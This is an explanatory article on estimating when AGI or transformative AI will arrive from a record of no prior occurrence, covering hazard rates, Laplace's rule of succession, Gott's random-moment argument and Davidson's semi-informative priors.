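# Estimating when transformative AI will arrive from a record with no prior occurrence

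## What a hazard rate is and what an empty record can show

Forecasts of AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability or effect, usually stated as a probability by a certain date or a probability per year. The two events forecast most often are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost, and transformative AI, which is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. They need not arrive together. Narrow systems might remake the economy without any of them being general, and a general system might exist for some years before it changed much outside the laboratory.

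For many rare events, a forecaster can start by counting past occurrences. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, use the example of very large earthquakes in Chile. Fourteen of magnitude 8 or above occurred from 1906 to 2022, roughly one every eight or nine years. Most people would say AGI has not yet occurred, so its count is zero.

Davidson (2021) poses the problem as a thought experiment in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Someone goes into isolation in 1956. Once a year, they learn only how much labour and computing power has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet. What probability should they give to AGI by some later date?

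The count usually starts in 1956 because most people treat a workshop at Dartmouth College that summer as the beginning of AI as a field. AGI has been one of the field's central aims ever since. The start date matters because failure is informative only while people are trying. The absence of AGI in the 1850s is almost no evidence of how hard it is to build. Other start dates are possible, but counting from Dartmouth gives 70 years without AGI by 2026. Suppose a forecaster knows only that. What is the probability that AGI arrives in the next ten years?

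### Whether the record is still empty

In 2026 several prominent people hold that AGI is already here. In a February Comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current language models qualify. According to a university account by Erika Johnson, they require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every task, since no individual human has either. They sort the evidence into tiers, from adequate conversation, through olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, to revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that the leading models have passed all but the last tier.

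Claims from industry followed in September, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates the arrival of AGI earlier. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. On this view, generality is separate from skill, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good.

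Plenty of experts disagree. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Information Age, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which tested Astra on its own benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, called the result meaningful progress but declined to call the model AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts AGI two to three years away, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. He had long said five to ten years, and at the start of 2026 he said three to five. His standard for AGI is original thought, meaning that a system given only the science available before 1901 should be able to derive Einstein's 1905 papers.

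Much of this dispute is about the definition. Chen and colleagues compare a model with one person. Davidson asks for programs that perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money, a standard no single person could meet. The test in OpenAI's charter is "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is looser about which tasks count but stricter about how well the system must do them. It is also not always clear which tasks a definition includes. Commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, Daniel Story objected that the *Nature* piece starts from the tasks humans can do and then dismisses the demand for those that need a body as anthropocentric.

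Under the definition given at the start, which includes the phrase "virtually any" and a cost condition, the record still looks empty, though less clearly than it did a few years ago. In the scores AGI Society collected, Astra gets 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Humans would not get full marks on such tests either, so the scores are not conclusive, but they count against the claim that Astra can do "virtually any cognitive task". Readers who find Chen and colleagues convincing can take what follows to be about a stricter event, such as transformative AI.

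An event that is vaguely defined is also hard to date. The *Nature* article itself says that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", in a passage quoted by Daily Nous. If reasonable observers could date the arrival anywhere within a five-year span, a probability for a single year means little, though a probability for a whole decade is less affected.

### Hazard rate and survival probability

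A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For example, the hazard rate actuaries use for death at age 90 is the death rate among people who have reached 90. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that the event has not happened by time t.

Either quantity fixes the other. Write h(t) for the hazard at time t. In each short interval dt, a fraction h(t)dt of the remaining probability drops away, so that

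S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

If the hazard is constant at r, the integral is rt, and S(t) = exp(−rt). Multiplication gives the same answer if each year is divided into n slices, each with a chance r/n of containing the event. The probability of getting through t years without the event is then (1 − r/n)^(nt), which approaches exp(−rt) as n grows. The chance of the event in any one year is therefore lower than the rate. A rate of 0.05 per year gives a 4.9% chance, and at lower rates the difference is negligible.

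In a Poisson process, the hazard is constant, so the chance of an event does not depend on how long ago the last one happened. Radioactive decay is the textbook case. If AGI worked like this, the chance of its arrival in 2027 would be the same as the chance in 1957, given that it had not come before. Although the rate itself is constant, a forecaster who does not know it will lower their estimate of it with each empty year, because empty years are more likely when the rate is low.

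In a renewal process, the probability of an event depends on the time since the last one. An example is a lamp whose bulb is replaced whenever it burns out. A very old bulb is less likely than a new one to last the week, so the hazard rises as the bulb ages and drops back at each replacement. AGI has no earlier occurrence to measure from, so anyone using a renewal model for it has to choose a starting time.

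### What 70 empty years rule out

If the hazard has been constant at r since 1956, the probability of 70 years without an arrival is exp(−70r), and the probability of arrival in the next ten years is 1 − exp(−10r).

| Constant rate per year | Chance of 70 empty years | Chance of arrival in the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9.5% |
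| 1 in 20 | 3% | 39% |

An annual rate of 1 in 20 is hard to believe, because the chance of going 70 years without AGI would then have been only about 3%. That chance rises to about 50% at a rate of 1 in 100 and 93% at 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians compare two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the evidence. The empty record favors a rate of 1 in 100 over 1 in 20 by about 16 to 1, which is substantial. It favors 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100 by less than 2 to 1, although those rates differ by a factor of ten rather than five. It favors 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only 1.07 to 1. The record is therefore least useful for choosing among low rates, where forecasters most need help because each tenfold change in the rate changes the ten-year forecast about tenfold.

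Statisticians have a shortcut for the upper limit, called the "rule of three". The limit is the rate r that would leave only a 5% chance of an empty record of length T. Setting exp(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = 2.996, so r is very nearly 3/T. For 70 years, that is 3/70, or 4.3% a year. The rule also applies in medicine. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 1 in 100.

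The 95% means that if the true rate were above 4.3%, a record this empty would turn up less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 4.3%, because that would also depend on how plausible the various rates were to begin with. The bound falls slowly, and would take 300 empty years, until 2256, to reach 1% a year.

At a rate of 4.3%, the chance of AGI within ten years is about 35%. By this standard, 70 years of failure are compatible with any ten-year probability from zero to about 35%.

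### Why every forecast needs something more

Dividing the number of events by the number of years gives a poor single estimate of the hazard rate when the record is empty. Here it gives 0/70, or zero, which is also the rate that makes an empty record most probable. But a rate of zero would mean that AGI is impossible, and hardly anyone would conclude that from 70 years of failure. Davidson makes the same point with sunrises. Someone who has watched three of them, and knows nothing else, should not be certain of a fourth.

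Bayesian statistics avoids an estimate of zero by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before seeing the evidence. To get the posterior, the updated distribution, we multiply the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the evidence given that rate, then rescale so that the total is 1. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thinks annual rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 20 are equally likely. This forecaster's chance of AGI within ten years starts at 17%. After 70 years without AGI, the weights have moved to 64%, 34% and 2%, and the chance for the next ten years has dropped to 4.7%. A colleague who began with nine-tenths of the weight on 1 in 1,000, and split the rest evenly, would now say 1.3%. Both saw the same record and calculated correctly, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than three because they started with different priors.

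Sevilla and Erdil try the natural candidate for a prior neutral enough to let the record alone determine the estimate. It is proportional to 1/r, so it gives the same answers whether one measures time in days or decades. This prior works once the record contains at least one event. With no events, the posterior piles up without limit near r = 0, and the formula gives a 100% probability of no event over any future period, however long. Sevilla and Erdil call this result absurd and fix it by adding one "virtual success", an imagined past event. The fix is reasonable enough, but the imagined event is an assumption, and they warn that it makes low rates artificially unlikely.

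Davidson likewise concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low forecast. In Davidson's 2021 framework, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from an expectation, formed before AI research began, that building it would take hundreds or thousands of years. The colleague with nine-tenths of the weight on 1 in 1,000 started with such an expectation.

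The hazard rate therefore has to come partly from something other than the record, and forecasters have proposed several sources. The simplest approach uses only the elapsed time and a general rule for events nobody has seen, such as Laplace's rule of succession. Another estimates the rate from comparable technologies, based on how long other ambitious research efforts took to succeed. A third borrows from earthquake forecasting and lets the hazard rise over time, as it does when strain builds up on a fault. Some forecasters instead use indirect evidence, such as near misses and measured progress towards the goal. Some critics doubt that a number from any of these sources means much.

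## Setting the rate from elapsed time alone

Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, imagine a tourist in a park of geysers who has no idea how long geysers erupt. Signs show that one geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. The tourist would not be surprised if the first stopped in the next few minutes, but would be amazed to have arrived just in time to see the second stop. The age of an eruption therefore seems to be evidence about how much longer it will last, even for someone with no theory of geysers.

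A forecaster can treat the stretch without AGI in the same way, as something 70 years old and still running. There is a good case for using only its length. People dispute which technologies are comparable to AGI and how close current systems are to it, but the length of the wait is fairly clear once they agree on a start date. Two forecasters who accept the same rule and start date get the same number, whatever they hope or fear. According to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, some statisticians call a prior of this sort a "public policy prior" because anyone can use it. Another reason is that someone who cannot say whether AGI takes decades or millennia has only the wait so far as a timescale, so their forecast for the next t years can depend only on the ratio of t to that wait.

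### Laplace's rule

The classic method of this kind is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the late eighteenth century. Suppose each year is a trial with the same unknown probability p of producing AGI, and that at the outset every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures the posterior for p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of success on the next trial is the average of p under that posterior:

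∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2).

If s of the n trials had succeeded, the same method would give (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the success rate after adding two virtual trials to the record, one success and one failure.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, remarks that Laplace has perhaps been ridiculed more for this than for anything else he wrote. His critics tend to leave out his next sentence, where he says the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise.

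Davidson applied the rule to AGI in 2021, mainly to show what was wrong with it. Counting 64 failed years gives a 1/66 probability of AGI in the next year. The probability of 16 more failed years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% probability of AGI by 2036. With 70 failed years, the rule gives 1/72 for the next year and 12.3% for the next ten.

### Cutting the calendar more finely

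The derivation allows trials of any length. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the problem this causes with two imaginary seismologists, Ada and Byron, whose seismograph has recorded no earthquake in ten years. Ada treats the decade as one failed trial and gets a probability of 2/3 that the next decade will also pass without an earthquake. Byron treats it as ten failed trials, multiplies 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, and gets 11/21, or about 52%. Dividing the decade into N trials gives (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as N grows.

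Ada and Byron have the same data, and both start from a uniform prior. Ada's is uniform over the chance of an earthquake in a decade, so before looking at the seismograph she gives a decade without an earthquake a probability of 1/2. Byron's is uniform over the chance of an earthquake in a single year, so he gives the same outcome a probability of only 1/11. Although his prior is neutral about any single year, it makes him fairly sure of an earthquake within the decade.

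For AGI in 2026 the choice hardly matters. The probability of arrival in the next ten years is 11.1% if a trial is a decade, 12.3% if it is a year and 12.5% if it is a day. The forecaster Nuño Sempere made much the same point in a comment on Davidson's forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (2021). Davidson agreed, but pointed out that the unit stops mattering only after so many failures that anyone following the rule would have strongly expected AGI already. Early on it matters a great deal. For someone starting in 1956, the probability of AGI within ten years is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. (A trial need not be a stretch of the calendar at all. It could be a year of one researcher's work, for example.)

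### A formula that does not depend on the unit

Sevilla and Erdil remove the unit by letting the trials shrink to nothing, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. Divide the T empty years into N trials, so that the next t years contain Nt/T more. Laplace's rule gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 1 + Nt/T) that all of these fail too. As N grows, this approaches

T/(T + t).

Under the time-invariant Laplace rule, after T = 70 years without AGI, the probability of another t = 10 years without it is 70/80, so the probability that AGI arrives within those ten years is 12.5%.

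A Poisson process with an unknown rate r gives the same result if the prior is uniform over all rates from zero upwards. After T years without an event, the posterior density is T·exp(−rT). Averaging exp(−rt), the probability of no event in the next t years, over this posterior gives T/(T + t). The prior is improper, meaning that it integrates to infinity rather than 1, but the posterior is a proper probability distribution.

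A uniform prior is one of several ways to express ignorance about a rate. If the prior is proportional to r^(a−1), the probability that t more years pass without the event is (T/(T + t))^a, and a acts as the number of virtual successes. Three values of a are common.

| Prior on the rate r | Virtual successes | AGI within ten years | Even odds of AGI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 12.5% | 2096 |
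| Jeffreys, proportional to 1/√r | 1/2 | 6.5% | 2236 |
| Scale-invariant, proportional to 1/r | 0 | no usable answer | no usable answer |

The Jeffreys prior gives the same forecasts whether one describes the process by its rate, its average waiting time or another function of the rate. The uniform prior does not, because spreading belief evenly over rates spreads it unevenly over waiting times. The Jeffreys prior also puts relatively more weight on low rates, so its forecasts are lower. In 2021, Davidson found a similar gap with yearly trials, where switching from Laplace's prior to Jeffreys's cut the probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 11%.

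The scale-invariant prior breaks down when the record contains no successes. Adding one virtual success to it gives the first row of the table, and adding half a success would give the second. Sevilla and Erdil give two reasons for adding a whole one. First, the limit of Laplace's rule gives the same result. Second, so does a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a scheme that gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. They consider only programs that print k zeros and then ones forever. A standard way of encoding k gives each program a weight of roughly 1/k², which leads to T/(T + t). Both derivations assume that success will come eventually.

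These are reasonable grounds for choosing one virtual success, but not knowing the time scale doesn't require that choice. Every forecast of the form (T/(T + t))^a depends only on the ratio of t to T and stays consistent as years pass without an arrival. The elapsed time determines T, but the forecaster still has to choose a, and lowering it from 1 to 1/2 nearly halves the ten-year probability of arrival.

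### Why the estimate falls while the rate stays constant

Under the uniform prior, the estimated hazard after T empty years is 1/T. That is 10% a year in 1966, 1.4% in 2026 and, if AGI has still not arrived, 0.7% in 2096. The estimate falls with each empty year, even though the model assumes that the true rate never changes.

Years without transformative AI change the weight on each possible rate, counting most heavily against the high ones. The forecaster in the previous section began with three equally likely rates. Over the 70 years, the weighted average of those rates fell from 2.0% a year to 0.5%, although the rates stayed the same.

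Demographers have a version of this too. The risk of death falls during early life, and *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) shows that some shapes of that fall can be explained without any individual's risk changing. If each person's risk is constant but some people have higher risks than others, those at high risk tend to die early, and the survivors are increasingly those at low risk. AGI has only one arrival rate, and the mixture of high and low rates exists only in the forecaster's beliefs, so the fall in the estimated rate is not evidence that progress has slowed.

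Oddly, the median remaining wait always equals the wait so far. The date of even odds was therefore 1976 for a forecaster in 1966, 2036 for one in 1996 and 2096 for one in 2026. It moves two years later for every year that passes. This resembles Lindy's law, which holds that the longer a technology or institution has lasted, the longer it is likely to last. But *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) states that law in terms of the average remaining life. Under the time-invariant rule, the average remaining wait is infinite because very long waits remain too probable, so only the median is useful. Someone who thought progress toward AGI built up like strain on a fault would instead take 70 years without AGI as a sign that it was nearer.

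### Gott's random moment

Gott reached the same formula without mentioning rates. As he later told the story in *New Scientist*, he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that if nothing was special about the timing of his visit, there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. In that case, it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit, and he published the argument in *Nature* in 1993.

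Let f be the fraction of a thing's total duration that has passed when someone observes it. If the moment of observation is random, f is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The future will be at least Y times as long as the past whenever f is at most 1/(1 + Y), which has probability 1/(1 + Y). Setting Y = t/T gives T/(T + t), the probability that something that has lasted T years will last at least t more. After 70 years without AGI, the probability of another ten without it is therefore 87.5%, which leaves 12.5% for arrival within that time. Gott usually states a 95% interval for the remaining duration, from 1/39 of the past duration to 39 times it. For AGI, that interval runs from late 2027 to the year 4756.

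The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts the statement about f for a phenomenon whose age nobody has looked up, but denies that it predicts anything. A forecaster who knows the age should take their prior over total durations, remove every duration shorter than that age, and rescale the rest. Suppose a certain kind of process always lasts exactly 100 years. Someone who visits at a random time has an even chance of arriving in the first half, but once they learn that the process is 30 years old, they know it has 70 years left, whether or not they arrived at random.

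In 1999 Caves set up a bet on Gott's rule. He listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six that were over ten years old. By the rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. If the rule was right, Gott could expect to gain $3,000 across the six bets. Gott said that he did not do bets. By 2008 all six dogs had died, none having reached twice its 1999 age.

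Gott replies that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that the formula works for a random dog or for the whole list. He also reports tests of the formula. Of the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day his *Nature* paper appeared, 40 had closed by the time he wrote in 2007, all within the 95% limits. For the 313 world leaders then in power, the success rate was 94.55%. But *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Caves's earlier paper on the subject, points out that almost anyone can score well with intervals that wide, and that the better test is the high probability the rule gives to very long futures. The rule gave *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, a one-in-ten chance of publishing for more than another 1,107 years. The tests also cover whole collections of things of mixed ages, where Caves agrees that the formula holds.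 The wait for AGI is more like one of the old dogs, because it is a single case of known age.

The dispute about the dogs comes from a disagreement about priors. Caves shows that Gott's formula holds for a known age if the prior over total durations D is proportional to 1/D². Gott starts with a prior proportional to 1/D, which writers on this topic confusingly call the Jeffreys prior, and multiplies it by another 1/D for the chance of observing the thing at exactly its present age. Caves objects that long-lived things are more likely to be in progress when someone comes to look, which adds a factor of D and cancels the second 1/D. Monton and Kierland answer that the prior may already describe things now in progress, and so include that factor. They do not think rationality settles which reading to use.

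A forecaster of AGI can avoid this dispute, because a uniform prior over Poisson rates already implies a 1/D² prior over waiting times. The integral of r·exp(−rD) over all rates is 1/D². By the same calculation, the scale-invariant prior implies 1/D, which is Gott's starting point. His random moment therefore has the same effect as the virtual success, an equivalence Sevilla and Erdil note in a footnote. Caves's criticism removes one reason for adding the virtual success, but the other reasons can still support the time-invariant rule.

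It is also doubtful that 2026 is a random moment in the wait. Gott would not use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Interest in AI timelines may create the opposite bias, toward the end of the wait. A commenter, avturchin, argued under Davidson's post that near the end of the wait, far more people ask when AGI will come. If their number grows exponentially, the typical one lives only one doubling time before AGI. That would make the predicted arrival much sooner, but it assumes that growing interest leads up to the real arrival, and interest in AI has also surged before past disappointments.

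Monton and Kierland quote a blunter objection from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who says that without data "you should go out and get some." They reply that data are hard to get for some questions, and that people may need a forecast in the meantime. They also doubt that anyone could be as unsurprised by the end of the old eruption as by the end of the new one.

### The rule's own record since 1956

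A forecaster who had used Laplace's rule from the start would have done badly. Applied in 1956 with yearly trials, the rule gives a 50% probability of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson considers this implausible, since highly ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

The time-invariant rule gives no forecast at T = 0, but it could have produced one every ten years from 1966. The probabilities of AGI within the following decade would have been 50%, 33%, 25%, 20%, 17% and 14%, and AGI did not arrive in any of the six decades. In 1966 the rule would have given that outcome a probability of 10/70, or 14%, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. The six forecasts were not separate tests, because a single late arrival would explain all the misses. The yearly rule, started in 1956, gave 70 years without AGI a probability of 1/71, or 1.4%. Most of the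 yearly rule's failure therefore comes from the first decade, when there was almost no record and the forecast depended almost entirely on the prior.

Davidson argues that if the starting probability was too high, the probability after 64 failures is too high as well, because lowering one lowers the other. Replying to Sempere, however, Davidson gives an example in which a higher starting probability leads to a lower forecast. Someone starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and an 80% belief in Laplace's rule. By 2020 the failures have raised the belief in impossibility to 92%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is just 1.6%. If the rule had given the first year a chance of only 1 in 100, the belief in impossibility would have risen to 29%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 would be 6.3%. The forecasts differ this way because the failures are stronger evidence against a rule that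 made early success more likely.

Sempere thought the 1956 figures more defensible than they look. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop predicted that ten people could make a significant advance on one or more problems in two months, so high initial odds at least matched the optimism of the time. But such an advance falls far short of AGI, and Davidson replied that odds like these would have been too high whoever held them. Sempere also worried about double counting. People call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because 65 years of effort have failed to produce it, so a forecaster who lowers the estimate once for the ambition and again for the failures may be using the same evidence twice. Davidson answered that automating nearly all labor would have seemed highly ambitious in 1956 too, but acknowledged that hindsight might have made his own range too low.

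### Whether anyone knows so little

Defenders of the rule say that examples like 1956 misuse it, because it is only for people with no other knowledge. Richard Price gave a similar warning in 1764, when he published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability. He wrote that such calculations "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature" (quoted by Zabell). Sevilla and Erdil likewise advise against their formula when the record is much shorter than the period to forecast, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Gott grants that records of similar cases, where they exist, usually give narrower predictions. *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a short wiki note written in reply to Davidson, compares the problem to estimating how long a building will stand. The rule would give a wrong answer to someone who had never seen a building, but so would any other method with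 so little data.

The defense is sound, but it leaves very few cases where the rule applies. Zabell calls appeals to total ignorance fatally flawed because understanding the description of an event involves knowing something about it. John Maynard Keynes asked whether a person who knows no Arabic should give even odds to every statement in Arabic. A forecaster who counts the years without AGI must know what AGI is, and so must know that it would do nearly all human mental work and that many people have tried to build it.

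Caves proposes a more practical condition, that the formula be used only where one can identify no relevant time scales. His example is the Chicago Cubs, who by 2008 had gone about a century without winning baseball's World Series. Gott's rule gave them an even chance of waiting another 99 years. If each of the 30 clubs had an equal chance every season, the probability of waiting that long would be only 3.5%, and the length of players' and managers' careers also suggests a much shorter wait. The Cubs won in 2016. AGI also has candidate time scales, such as how long other ambitious technologies took and how fast computing power grows, though people disagree about which of them matter.

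The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan called the probabilities from Laplace's rule "merely minima", which other knowledge could raise. This is true of the probability that the sun will rise, which learning some astronomy can only increase. But other knowledge could move the 12.5% for AGI in either direction, since the difficulty of ambitious research is a reason to lower it and the abilities of current systems are a reason to raise it.

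## Setting the rate from comparable technologies

Laplace's rule doesn't take into account that ambitious research usually takes decades, which anyone at Dartmouth in 1956 could have known. In 2021 Davidson kept the rule's way of counting failures but let the forecaster choose the starting estimate, using common sense and the history of other technologies. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior". He leaves out evidence about how AI systems work and how good they have become, so that a forecaster can add it afterwards.

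### The four inputs

A forecaster using this framework has to choose four things:

- The first-trial probability, p, is the chance that the first trial succeeds, judged before any failure. Laplace's rule makes it 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes sets how fast failures lower the estimate. With fewer of them, it falls faster.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The trial definition is the unit for counting them. Here it is a calendar year unless stated otherwise.

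The first two inputs amount to an imaginary record. With p = 1/300 and one virtual success, it is as if the forecaster had already seen one success and 299 failures. After n real failures there has been one success in 300 + n observations, so the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(300 + n). For any p, it is

1/(1/p + n).

With v virtual successes, n/v takes the place of n.

By the end of 2020, 64 years had failed, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364. The probability that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. After 70 failed years, the probability that the next ten also fail is 369/379, so AGI has a 2.6% chance of arriving within ten years, compared with 12.5% under the time-invariant rule. Davidson's forecaster in effect applies that rule to a wait of 369 years instead of 70, and so gives AGI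 a 50% chance of arriving by 2395.

Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes by judging which updates look sensible, and he favors between 0.5 and 1. Suppose p, the initial yearly chance of success, is 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow. With 0.1 virtual successes, the yearly chance drops to 1/600. He thinks this is far too large a fall, because 50 failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. With 10 virtual successes, it drops only to 1/105, and even 100 failures would lower it only to 1/110, which he considers too small a change. The choice within his preferred range matters little, since using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the 2.6% only to 2.2%.

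The start date matters more when p is high. Besides 1956, Davidson tries 2000, roughly when a billion dollars first bought as much computing power as he attributes to a human brain. For p = 1/100, the later start raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%, because it leaves fewer years without AGI to count. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, and the probability would then fall to 0.22%. But this counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year now. When Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as only 139 modern ones, and the probability rises to 5.0%.

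Choosing p together with the trial definition also removes the problem that Ada and Byron had. If a forecaster assigns a 10% chance to AGI in the first 20 years, p is 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2161 for monthly ones, and both give the same forecast for every later period. But measuring trials in researcher-years or computing power instead of time raises Davidson's central figure for 2036 from 4% to 8% or 15%, respectively.

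### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the framework, points out that the framework depends heavily on p. Davidson agrees that p is the most important input and among the least certain. He estimates it from four reference classes and calls the argument from each one fairly weak.

He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the report, lists ten advances to show how much such fields have achieved.

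| Advance | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| From no knowledge of electrons or quanta to the standard model of particle physics | 1895–1970 | 75 |
| From no knowledge of the strong nuclear force to the atom bomb | 1930–1945 | 15 |
| From Lavoisier's list of elements to Mendeleev's periodic table | 1789–1871 | 82 |
| From not knowing the parts of DNA to knowing how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927–1957 | 30 |
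| From folk remedies for infection to most of today's classes of antibiotics | 1900–1962 | 62 |
| From no controlled powered flight to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet | 1900–1969 | 69 |
| From the first general-purpose digital computer to three billion internet users | 1945–2015 | 70 |
| From the first solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881–2017 | 136 |
| Electrification of the United States and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 |
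| From the first commercial steam engine to 80% of US power | 1712–1860 | 148 |

The average is a little under 80 years. If AGI were a typical member of this list, p would be between 1/100 and 1/50, and Davidson takes 1/50 as his optimistic estimate. His conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success in the first century of work. AGI may be harder than anything on the list, and may need thousands of separate systems for different tasks. Researchers may also make more progress when they explore freely than when they pursue a goal fixed in advance. The largest problem is that he picked these cases because they succeeded. He reduces p by a factor of three for that alone. He would reduce it further, but AI already resembles the successes in that researchers have kept at it for decades and most experts think AGI is feasible. He suggests a floor of 1/3000, since anything lower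 would mean less than about a 3% chance in 100 years of sustained effort.

Another weakness of the list is that in four of the ten cases (computers, solar panels, electrification and steam), the technology already existed at the start of the period, and the years measure how long it took to spread. By the definition used here, AGI arrives when somebody first builds it, so these cases are little help in estimating how long that should take.

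Two other reference classes give upper limits on the annual probability of AGI. One consists of technological developments that transformed work and society. AGI would be such a development, so its probability in a given year cannot exceed the probability that at least one development of that kind occurs. Davidson assumes there have been two such developments so far, spreads the probability over history in proportion to technological progress, and arrives at a limit of 1/130. He considers this limit only somewhat informative because there are so few cases, and possibly none that match AGI in impact.

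The other ceiling comes from checking what the method would imply if it were applied to every ambitious technology now under development. Davidson supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive in a decade. That is less than 0.5 successes per 100 technology-years, or 1 in 200 a year for each technology. A first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after about 100 failures, so he sets the ceiling at 1/100. If he expects only 0.25 technologies per decade, the ceiling is 1/300. He gives very little weight to these exact numbers.

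The fourth class, notable mathematical conjectures, suggests a rate of about 1/170. It has the best data, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

Davidson combines the four classes by judgment. He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher", and accepts that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. Reviewers suggested other classes that he did not work through. One was ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead cheaply into gold, most of which remain unfulfilled. Another was how long technologies took to go from first idea to realization, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. A forecaster who took either as the closest match for AGI could arrive at a rate well below 1/1000.

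### Why decades of failure change so little

How much the absence of AGI so far lowers the forecast depends on the forecaster's starting rate. These are the chances of AGI within ten years, assuming one virtual success and yearly trials from 1956.

| First-trial probability | Forecast in 1956 | Forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
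| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.99% | 0.93% |
| 1/3000 | 0.33% | 0.32% |

Seventy failures cut Laplace's forecast to about a seventh of its starting value. They cut the forecast of someone who started at 1/1000 by less than a tenth, because that person already expected 70 failures. If a forecaster now gives AGI a 1% chance within ten years and says this is because researchers have tried since 1956 and failed, that explanation is wrong, because nearly all of the pessimism came from the starting estimate.

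With these settings, the failures keep the forecast for the next ten years at or below 12.5%, however close p is to 1. A later start date, a different kind of trial or more virtual successes would raise that limit.

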